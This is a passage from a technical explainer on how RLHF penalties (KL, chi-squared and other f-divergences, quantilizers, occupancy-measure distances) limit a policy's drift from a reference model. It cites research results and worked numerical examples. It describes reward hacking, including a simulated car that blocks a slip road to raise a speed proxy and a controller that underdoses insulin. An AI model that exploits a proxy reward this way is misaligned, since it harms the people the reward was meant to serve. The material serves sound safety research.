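| Llama-2-7B, $\beta=1$ | new, $\alpha=0.3$ | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, $\beta=0.1$ | KL | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, $\beta=0.1$ | new, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, but responses became about twice as long and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the model itself, rose. Entropy fell, even though the new term rewards it. (The entropy figures look like averages per token, so the longer responses may still have been more varied as a whole.)

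A divergence of 1.57 is still large, since a model that always gave the same one of two responses the reward model rated equally would score only 0.69. The 41% for OPT comes from an experiment in which the researchers divided the rewards by $\beta=0.1$, which makes the preferences the model has to match much more extreme. At $\beta=1$, with the same threshold, the divergence fell from 1.17 to 0.89, or 24%. Because the measure compares the model with a reward model, a lower divergence doesn't establish that people would find the answers more representative.

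### An overconfident reference

A reference can also distort training by being too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* reports that this happens where a reference has little data. Its experiments used neural networks trained to predict an expert's actions in simulated robot tasks, including opening a door with a robotic hand. For each situation, the network predicted an average action and a variance, which represents how much the expert's action might differ from that average.

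The network's variance should have been high far from the demonstrations to reflect uncertainty, but it fell almost to zero there and kept falling as training continued. Maximum-likelihood training, which makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, uses the network's capacity to fit the demonstrations and does nothing to keep the variance high elsewhere.

The KL penalty grows as the reference model's variance shrinks. If that variance is too low in unfamiliar situations, the penalty is strongest where the reference is least reliable. A very large KL may therefore mean only that the reference was confidently wrong about an unfamiliar situation.

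Setting a minimum variance keeps the numbers finite but doesn't make the reference less certain in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, so the penalty still pulls the policy towards poor actions. The researchers instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. On the door task, they compared references that differed only in their uncertainty. All had the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. Policies trained with the Gaussian process's uncertainty opened the door nearly 100% of the time. Those trained with the neural networks' uncertainty never exceeded 20% and eventually got worse, even though the networks' variance had a floor of about 0.01.

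These are robot-control experiments, but overconfidence would distort KL for language models too. If a reference gives a sensible token a probability of one in ten million, always choosing that token adds 16 nats to the KL. If a better-calibrated reference gave it 1%, the same choice would add 4.6 nats. The imitators that Cohen and colleagues worry about have the opposite fault: they give too much probability to actions their demonstrators would avoid.

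### Is human text a good prior?

Despite these faults, developers have good reason to let the reference model influence the result. Text from the web and from paid demonstrators contains knowledge, norms and habits of reasoning that no reward model fully captures. If that text is already close to what people want, training only has to adjust the reference model's behaviour, which is easier than teaching good behaviour from scratch. The reward model then has to be accurate only for text that resembles what people write. In Bayesian terms, the reference model acts as a prior, which a developer should want if they don't fully trust the reward model.

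The opposing view is that staying near the reference is a temporary substitute for a better reward. For example, a developer who wants ten different answers can reward the model for producing them, and web text gives little guidance on how varied the answers should be. On this view, a KL penalty is useful mainly for maintaining exploration and keeping the policy from changing faster than the reward model can be updated. Human text also contains faults, such as the insults and falsehoods that Korbak mentions, and training on it can teach a model to favour common opinions over rare ones.

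Much of this disagreement depends on whether people can ever give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a complicated claim is true. If they can, the reward should eventually override the reference model, but otherwise the reference model may be the better guide, at least where the people who wrote its training text knew the answer.

Both sides could be right about different prompts, but the penalty can't distinguish between those prompts. It weights the reference's log-odds against the reward using $\beta$, which is usually the same for every prompt. The reference's probabilities encode both the fact that Paris is in France and a tendency to suggest coffee, so a weaker penalty reduces the influence of both.

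### Reasoning models without a fixed anchor

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the reference model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, presents the training method, which has no KL penalty, used for some of the models that Meng and colleagues analysed. *DAPO* argues that RLHF aims to align a model without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move a long way, so the restriction isn't necessary. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one.

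The recipe raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from near zero to 50%, compared with 30% for a basic version of GRPO. The paper tests its improvements by adding them one at a time, but removing the KL penalty isn't one of the steps, so the results don't show how much that change contributed.

They do show that a model can learn to solve hard mathematics problems without an anchor, when the starting model almost always fails and a program can check the answer. The checker doesn't measure whether the reasoning is readable or whether the model stays polite and honest in other conversations. Although a policy has to move far to learn mathematics, some of the behaviour it loses may be worth keeping. *DAPO* still limits how much each round of updates can raise or lower a token's probability, but that limit moves with the policy, as Huang and colleagues' filtered copy does, so it doesn't prevent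 gradual drift.

*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in removing the KL penalty. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, argues for keeping a small penalty. Its researchers say that the case for removing it applies mostly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write coherent reasoning. In their comparisons, a penalty with $\beta=0.0001$ and one of *DAPO*'s techniques each slowed the loss of variety in the model's output, and they used both.

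As training went on with a fixed reference, the KL term grew until it dominated the loss and updates shrank. The NVIDIA researchers periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving. In one case, continuing the first run caused a sharp drop on programming problems, while resetting and resuming with the same settings led to further gains. Each reset also restarted the optimiser, which tracks past gradients, and some later resets coincided with changes to the data, the rewards or the number of samples, so the recovery can't be attributed to the new reference alone.

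The logged KL is a poor record of total change if the reference model is reset, because it returns to zero at each reset even if the policy is already far from the original model. Resetting also doesn't remove inherited preferences. If the reward were equal for coffee and tea, the odds of coffee would stay at 9 to 1 after any number of resets. If the reward instead favoured coffee by enough to multiply the odds by 7/3 in each round of training to the optimum at $\beta=1$, three rounds with resets between them would raise the odds to $9\times(7/3)^3\approx114$ to 1, or a probability of 99%.

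### Choosing a better reference

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes it easier to see how a reference's mistakes persist. DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses, one labelled better than the other, and treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as an implicit reward. A policy can therefore give the better response the higher implicit reward and still be more likely to write the worse one. This happens, for example, if the reference favours the worse response 100 to 1 and training reduces this only to 5 to 1.

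In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found that this happens often. They trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B on pairs scored by GPT-4, with the starting model as the reference. The table shows how often the implicit reward and the policy ranked new pairs correctly, and the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

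| $\beta$ | Implicit reward ranks the pair correctly | Policy ranks the pair correctly | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

At $\beta=0.1$, a value that earlier projects had used, the policy ranked pairs no better than chance. Weakening the constraint corrected more of the reference's rankings, but below 0.01 the quality of the answers fell. A second model, Tulu 2, degenerated completely at 0.005. The constraint was preserving the reference's mistakes and its ability to write good answers at the same time. (Some of the incorrect rankings may just reflect length, since longer responses are less probable.)

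The reference model's mistakes last because of how DPO weights its gradient. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the weight on each preference pair depends on how much the policy's log-odds differ from the reference's. Suppose the reference favours the worse of two long responses by 50 nats, and training has reduced the policy's margin to 20. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05, so the policy learns from this pair at about a tenth of the original rate, even though it still strongly favours the worse response.

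One remedy is to use a stronger model as the reference. Liu and colleagues tried two and found that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar to the model being trained, probably in architecture or pretraining data. Objectives with no reference did no better than DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$. A good reference for DPO therefore has to be both capable and compatible with the model being trained, and its distance from intended behaviour reflects only its capability. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers methods that remove the reference or update it during training, and notes that a fixed reference keeps training stable but may limit how far the model can adapt.

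Another approach is to use several references. *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) did this for DPO with an approximate objective, and *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derived the exact solution for RLHF. If the penalty is a weighted average of the reverse KLs from each reference, with weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to one, the log-ratios combine into a single one:

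$$\sum_k\alpha_k\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\prod_k\pi_k(y)^{\alpha_k}}.$$

Training with several reference models is the same as training with one reference equal to their weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) notes that the experiments behind this result used only two references, so it is still unclear how well the method works with more.

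With equal weights, a reference that suggests coffee 90% of the time and another that suggests tea 90% of the time combine into one that suggests each half the time. But references that suggest coffee 90% and 80% of the time combine into one that suggests it 86% of the time. Averaging removes only biases that the references don't share, and models trained on much the same web text are likely to share many.

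## Do other f-divergences constrain behaviour better?

Developers can keep the same reference model but use a different f-divergence, which changes how steeply the penalty rises as the policy moves away from the reference. For example, if the policy always gives a response to which the reference assigns a probability of one in a million, the reverse KL is 13.8 nats, the chi-squared divergence is almost a million, and the total variation distance is just below 1.

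### One family, five penalties

All of these are f-divergences. If $u=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the ratio of a response's probabilities and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, then

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f\big(u(y)\big).$$

The condition for the optimal policy, $\beta f'(u)=r-\lambda$, gives a different rule for each choice of $f$, with $\lambda$ again making the probabilities sum to one:

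| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Optimal ratio $u$ for a response with reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ |
| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | $\beta/(\lambda-r)$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\big[u\log u-(u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\big]$ | $1/\big(2e^{2(\lambda-r)/\beta}-1\big)$ |
| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $1+(r-\lambda)/2\beta$, or 0 if this is negative |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | no such formula |

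*$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* states that $f'$ must be invertible and undefined at $u=0$ for the general formula to work without adjustment. For both KLs and for Jensen–Shannon, the slope of $f$ becomes infinitely steep as $u$ approaches zero, so the optimal policy never reduces a response's probability to zero. For chi-squared, the slope at zero is finite (−2), so the optimal policy can give a low-reward response zero probability. For total variation, the slope takes only two values, so it has no inverse.

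Reverse KL and chi-squared differ most in how they treat high rewards. Suppose $\beta=0.05$ and the reward model mistakenly gives a one-in-a-million response 1 point more than all the others. Reverse KL multiplies the response's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the optimal policy produces it 99.8% of the time. Chi-squared raises its probability only about 11-fold, to roughly one in 90,000.

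When a policy is close to the reference, the choice of $f$ matters as little as the direction of KL, because every smooth $f$ is approximately quadratic near $u=1$. The divergences differ more when the policy moves far from the reference or makes rare responses much more common.

### A one-in-a-million event under each limit

As with KL, a limit restricts an event's probability under the policy, $a$, only through its probability under the reference, $p$. For chi-squared,

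$$\frac{(a-p)^2}{p(1-p)}\le c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a\le p+\sqrt{c\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $c=1$ and $p$ at one in a million, $a$ can reach about one in a thousand. The table compares this with the other limits and with a cap on the largest ratio $u$, which isn't an f-divergence because it involves no averaging. A limit of 1 isn't equally strict for every divergence, so the last two columns set each limit at the value that just allows a behaviour to rise from 10% of responses to 50%, as in the clarifying-question example.

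| Quantity limited | Highest probability at a limit of 1 | Limit that allows 10% to become 50% | Highest probability at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 100% | 0.40 | 40% |
| Forward KL | 63% | 0.37 | 31% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 100% | 0.10 | 26% |
| Reverse KL | 9.5% | 0.51 | 5.2% |
| Chi-squared | 0.1% | 1.78 | 0.13% |
| Largest ratio | 0.00027% (for a cap of $e$) | 5 | 0.0005% |

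A limit on chi-squared constrains rare events much more tightly than a limit on reverse KL, even when both allow the same change in common behaviours. The relative difference grows as an event's probability $p$ under the reference model shrinks, because the chi-squared bound falls with the square root of $p$ and the KL bound falls only logarithmically. For a one-in-a-billion event, a limit of 1 allows the probability to rise to 0.003% under chi-squared and 5.9% under reverse KL.

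A very small KL limit can match this protection, but it also restricts everything else. A limit of 0.006 nats keeps a one-in-a-million event below one in a thousand, and would let a 10% behaviour rise only to about 13%. A chi-squared limit of 1 gives nearly the same protection and lets the 10% behaviour rise to 40%.

Chi-squared also gives a larger penalty than KL does to the exploits that Kwa and colleagues found for heavy-tailed rewards. In the Pareto example, all four exploits have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so aiming for more extreme scores no longer reduces the divergence needed for the gain, as it does under KL.

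This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the gain in average reward to $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of rewards under the reference. If $\sigma$ is finite, as it is for a lognormal distribution, a policy with almost no chi-squared divergence can raise average reward only slightly. The Pareto example is a borderline case with infinite variance. With heavier tails, extreme exploits again require very little divergence, even under chi-squared.

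### Quantilizers and a bound on cost

The cap in the last row of the table is the idea behind the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cohen and colleagues describe as closely related to KL regularisation. A quantilizer ranks the reference's responses by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction $q$, such as the best-scoring 1%, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference. No response becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable as it is under the reference, and no other policy under that cap has a higher average proxy reward.

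The cap limits harm without any assumption about the proxy reward. Let $c(y)\ge0$ be the true cost of a response, which nobody needs to know. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]=\sum_y\pi(y)\,c(y)\le\frac1q\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,c(y)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c].$$

Suppose one in a million of the reference model's responses does a million dollars of damage, for an average of one dollar per response. A quantilizer with $q=1\%$ causes at most 100 dollars of damage per response on average. Its KL from the reference is 4.6 nats, but other policies with the same KL can produce the damaging response 38% of the time, averaging about 380,000 dollars of damage per response.

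Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee, since it can't make any response more than $n$ times as probable as it is under the reference model. A plot of reward against KL doesn't show this practical advantage over a KL penalty.

However, the guarantee depends on how good the reference is. With $q=1\%$, a quantilizer can still recommend the painkiller brand every time, even though the reference recommends it only 1% of the time, if the reward model scores that brand highest. The cap is useful against harms that the reference almost never causes, but the developer has to choose $q$ without knowing how severe those harms are.

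### Why total variation is worse

Total variation is easy to interpret because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. But it treats an increase from 0% to 10% the same as one from 50% to 60%, so it gives no special protection against unprecedented behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result. If a policy maximises the proxy reward under a limit on total variation, only actions that are optimal for the proxy reward become more probable. This holds even if the reference perfectly imitates trustworthy people.

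The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy under the limit makes some suboptimal action more probable than the reference does. Moving a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from that action to a better one would increase the proxy reward. Lowering the first action's probability brings the policy closer to the reference by $\varepsilon$, and raising the second's takes it away by at most $\varepsilon$, so the new policy still satisfies the limit. The original policy therefore wasn't the best one under the limit, which contradicts the assumption.

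For example, suppose a reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and once in a billion responses it writes nonsense that the reward model overrates. The rewards are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, respectively. With a total variation limit of 0.1, the best policy writes the nonsense 10% of the time and still gives the good answer only 10% of the time. With a reverse KL penalty and $\beta=0.1$, the good answer rises to 86% of responses and the nonsense stays below one in 10 million.

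Cohen and colleagues consider settings where near-maximal proxy reward is itself dangerous. Under a total variation limit, all of the change in those settings goes towards the dangerous actions. They prefer KL because any policy with a finite KL from the reference gives zero probability to outcomes that are impossible under the reference. The same is true of the chi-squared divergence, so this argument supports it as well.

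### Why KL is too weak when preference data is limited

Chi-squared has a more specific advantage when the only evidence about the true reward is a fixed set of human comparisons. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, in which the reference model generates pairs of responses, people choose between them, and no one collects further labels during training.

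A reward model fitted to such data is accurate on average for responses that the reference tends to write. Let $e(y)$ be its error and $\varepsilon^2$ the average of $e(y)^2$ under the reference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average error on the responses that the policy writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u\,|e|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[u^2]\;\varepsilon^2}=\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

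Chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much less accurate the reward model can be on the policy's responses than on the reference's. KL gives no comparable bound. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1 on a set of responses that the reference produces one time in a million, and exact on all others. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses, so it has only a 2% chance of including any from this set. The reward model's average error can be 0.095 on responses from a policy with a KL of 1 nat, but it can't exceed 0.0014 if the policy's chi-squared divergence is 1.

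Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method called χPO. It changes one line of DPO, replacing the implicit reward $\beta\log u$ with

$$\beta\,(u+\log u).$$

It also clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards to a fixed range. The extra $u$ comes from a chi-squared penalty, defined with a factor of ½. The method keeps the logarithm, and hence a KL penalty, because the chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to zero, and then the reward the policy was trained on can no longer be recovered from it.

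If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under this mixed penalty makes no response more than about $1+R/\beta$ times as probable as it is under the reference model, ignoring constant factors. With KL alone, the ratio can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is about 21 with the mixed penalty and about 485 million with KL alone.

A four-response example in their paper illustrates the difference. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth ½, half the time and a poor answer, worth 0, almost as often. It gives each of two unusual answers with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One unusual answer is worth 1 and the other 0. There is about a 13% chance that neither appears in the data. In that case the data don't distinguish them, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

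With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty would give the worthless answer 96% of the time. Under the mixed penalty, it would give that answer 0.5% of the time and the safe answer 99% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to about 0.14 would bring the safe answer to 94% under KL, but the developer would need to know to choose that value. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that DPO can fail in this way for every $\beta$.

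The KL policy also lowers the probability of the safe answer from 50% to 4%, although people preferred it to the poor one in the data. Researchers have noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. Huang and colleagues point out that their example reproduces this effect, and that χPO raises the probability of the safe answer.

### A guarantee that depends on one good policy

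The main theorem compares the policy that χPO learns, $\hat\pi$, with any other policy $\pi^\star$. With a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall in average true reward is at most about

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $V$ is a bound on differences in implicit reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi^\star$ from the reference. If $\pi^\star$ always gives the same answer and the reference gives that answer half the time, $C$ is 2. If the reference gives it only 1% of the time, $C$ is 100, and the same accuracy requires 50 times as many comparisons.

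The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the largest $C$ of any policy the model could represent, including policies nobody would want. χPO needs the data to cover only one good policy. The policy it learns is then nearly as good as that one, and it can't be much worse than the reference.

The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The guarantee no longer holds if a single reward can't summarise preferences, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that in that case no algorithm can succeed with coverage of only one good policy, even if only two sets of preferences are possible. They offer an iterative version of χPO that needs broader coverage.

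The "true reward" in the theorem is whatever the labellers' choices reflect, so if labellers prefer flattering answers, χPO learns that preference more reliably. It protects against having too few comparisons, but not against comparisons that misrepresent what the designers want.

The coverage coefficient can also be very large for language. $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so it is at least 22,000 for a policy 10 nats from the reference and at least 485 million for one at 20 nats. The theorem gives no useful guarantee about competing with such a policy without more comparisons than that. Huang and colleagues note that some earlier methods have guarantees with tighter measures of coverage, which account for similarities between responses, but that their own technique doesn't seem able to use these measures.

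### What happened in training

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary to a baseline's, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
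| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard settings in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. χPO does better when $\beta$ is too small or training goes on too long. It is therefore less sensitive than DPO to poor choices of these settings, but these results don't establish that its best policy is better than that of a well-tuned DPO run.

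At the same $\beta$, χPO's policy also stayed much closer to the reference in KL, so some of its robustness may come from a stronger overall penalty rather than from the shape of chi-squared. A comparison at equal KL would help separate the two effects. The researchers call these experiments preliminary.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend DPO with ratings of how much better one response is than another. They prove that adding a chi-squared term improves their guarantee, so that it requires coverage of only one policy rather than all policies. But they found that the term could make training numerically unstable, and their main algorithms use the KL penalty alone.

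The size of the ratios is a likely cause. A response whose log-ratio is 20 contributes 20 to an estimate of KL, but 485 million to an estimate of chi-squared. Clipping, as in χPO, keeps the loss finite, but a preference pair outside the permitted range then produces no gradient and can't pull the policy back.

### From separate comparisons to a general theory

Researchers had tried other f-divergences before χPO. Go and colleagues (2023) used them to fit a policy to a chosen target distribution instead of penalising the policy's distance from the reference. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang and colleagues (2023) used several of them in DPO. Huang and colleagues credit that work with the general relation between reward and the optimal ratio. According to *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wang and colleagues also found that other divergences could make output more varied, but they gave no performance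 guarantees.

*$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, published in May 2026, gives such guarantees for training that collects new comparisons as it goes. For every $f$ that satisfies the condition on $f'$, one of its algorithms has a total shortfall that grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The constant multiplying this logarithm is smaller for a mixture of KL and chi-squared, and for the sum of forward and reverse KL, than for reverse KL alone. For forward KL, it is at least as large as for reverse KL.

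The constant depends on how strongly an error in the reward affects the policy. If the reward for one response is wrong by a small amount $\Delta$, and $\lambda$ stays fixed, the logarithm of that response's optimal probability changes by

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{u\,f''(u)}.$$

The second factor is 1 for reverse KL, $u$ for forward KL and $1/(1+2u)$ for the mixture with chi-squared. For a response that is already 10 times as probable as it is under the reference ($u = 10$), forward KL amplifies a further error tenfold, while the mixture reduces it to about a twentieth.

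This explains why chi-squared is more robust to errors in the reward, but the guarantees don't establish which divergence leads to the best behaviour. Each guarantee measures the shortfall from the optimum of its own penalised objective. A stricter divergence has an optimum closer to the reference, and learning that optimum quickly has limited value if the optimum is poor. The supporting experiments are simulations with ten actions and linear rewards, and involve no language model.

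### The cost of being strict

A penalty that prevents a mistaken reward from making rare responses common also prevents a correct reward from doing so. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training could raise its success rate to 50%. This change requires a reverse KL of at least 2.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of at least 249. A quantilizer with $q=1\%$ could raise the success rate to at most 10%.

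Huang and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula. Leaving out constants, the shortfall from a good policy with coverage $C$ is at most

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The second term is the improvement lost to the penalty, and the third is the damage from exploiting errors in the reward model. The best tradeoff is at $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, but developers don't know $C$ for the policy they hope to find, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best $\beta$ from data. When a reliable checker assigns the reward, $\varepsilon$ is small and there is little reason to give up that improvement. The case for chi-squared is strongest when the reward is uncertain and a modest improvement is enough.

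Other f-divergences also share two of KL's faults. The optimal policy still reflects the reference model's biases, and no f-divergence can distinguish a change in spelling from a change in a drug's dose. Some researchers instead apply chi-squared divergence to the states an agent visits, or use Wasserstein distances, which depend on how different the outcomes are.

In long responses, stricter divergences are even worse at distinguishing harmless changes from harmful ones. KL adds up from token to token, but one plus the chi-squared divergence multiplies when the choices are independent. The policy that always writes "large" instead of "big" at 50 positions has a KL of 35 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about $10^{15}$. Compared with a policy that always gives a harmful answer the reference gives once in a million responses, it is 2.5 times as far from the reference by KL and about a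 billion times as far by chi-squared.

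## Can distance be measured in outcomes or meaning instead?

A controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step than a standard controller would makes nearly the same decisions, but the patient's blood glucose can still drift to dangerous levels. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a simulation of this case to argue that a penalty should compare the situations that policies bring about, not only the actions they choose. Their proxy reward prioritized the cost of insulin, while the true reward was a standard measure of the patient's health risk, so training favoured smaller doses.

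Suppose each dose varies randomly with a standard deviation of one unit, and a policy lowers the average dose by a tenth of a unit. The KL for a single dose is only 0.005 nats. After 1,000 doses, the patient has received about 100 units less insulin, while random variation in the total is only about 32 units. Reductions in the same direction add up, and random variations mostly cancel. (A real controller also responds to glucose readings, which would offset some of the shortfall.)

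### A distance between the states that policies visit

The occupancy measure of a policy describes where the policy spends its time. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, it is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

A policy's occupancy measure is the share of steps on which the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later steps counting a little less. The policy's average reward is the average of $R(s,a)$ under this distribution, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward under any reward function.

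Laidlaw and colleagues then define what makes a proxy reward reasonable. Let $Z$ be the true reward and $\tilde Z$ the proxy reward, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the states and actions that the reference visits. The proxy is $r$-correlated if $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\tilde Z Z]=r$ for some $r>0$. The two rewards can still differ completely on states and actions that the reference never visits.

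Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. When the researchers trained a policy on speed alone, an autonomous car stopped permanently on the slip road. The cars behind it waited indefinitely, while traffic on the motorway moved faster because no one was merging.

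Theorem 5.1 limits how badly this can go. Write $\Delta$ for the policy's gain over the reference in average true reward, $\tilde\Delta$ for its gain in proxy reward, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ for the two rewards' standard deviations under the reference. If the policy visits only states and actions that the reference sometimes visits,

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde\Delta}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right).$$

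The proof uses the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, $\tilde Z-rZ$. Under the reference, this has mean 0 and variance $1-2r\cdot r+r^2=1-r^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on gains in average reward also applies to it, so $\tilde\Delta/\tilde\sigma-r\Delta/\sigma$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the theorem.

With $r=0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. The proxy reward can rise by at most 1 standard deviation at that divergence, which gives a guaranteed true gain of 0.5 standard deviations. With $r=0.3$, the largest guaranteed true gain is only 0.15.

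A developer could estimate $r$ by asking people to carefully evaluate a sample of the reference's behaviour, though the sample may miss rare and very harmful states. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a useful policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards, but the right-hand side of the bound isn't positive for any policy. In these cases, a developer who relied on the bound alone would stay with the reference.

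### Why small changes in action aren't enough

The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to actions in the same state. Theorem A.5 covers any penalty that increases with the average over steps of an f-divergence between these action distributions. For every such penalty, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference.

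In a simplified version of the construction, an agent starts in a good state and can leave it permanently for a bad one. The episode has a 1% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. The reference has a 1% chance per step of leaving the good state, and the policy has a 2% chance. The policy therefore spends about two thirds of its time in the bad state, compared with about half for the reference, at a KL of 0.0039 nats per decision. The proxy reward favours the bad state but is still correlated with the true reward, because the two agree in other states that the policy can't affect.

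If episodes become ten times longer and both probabilities of leaving become ten times smaller, the KL per decision falls to 0.00039 nats, but the extra time in the bad state stays the same. The average penalty per step therefore becomes negligible in a long enough episode, without the loss shrinking.

The total KL over the episode, by contrast, is about 0.13 nats in both versions. In general, the KL between two occupancy measures can't exceed the total KL between the actions (with later steps discounted), because the policy's states differ from the reference's only through its actions. Limiting the total, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, therefore limits changes in outcomes.

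But the total also includes changes in action that have no lasting effect. A policy that alternately raises and lowers the insulin dose by a tenth of a unit gives the patient the usual amount of insulin overall, but over 1,000 doses it accumulates 5 nats, the same as a policy that lowers every dose by a tenth of a unit. A limit tight enough to prevent the harmful steady reduction also prevents the harmless alternation. An occupancy penalty can be different for the two policies.

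### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

A language model can compute the probability of its own next token, but no policy can directly compute how often it will reach a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a discriminator, a small neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

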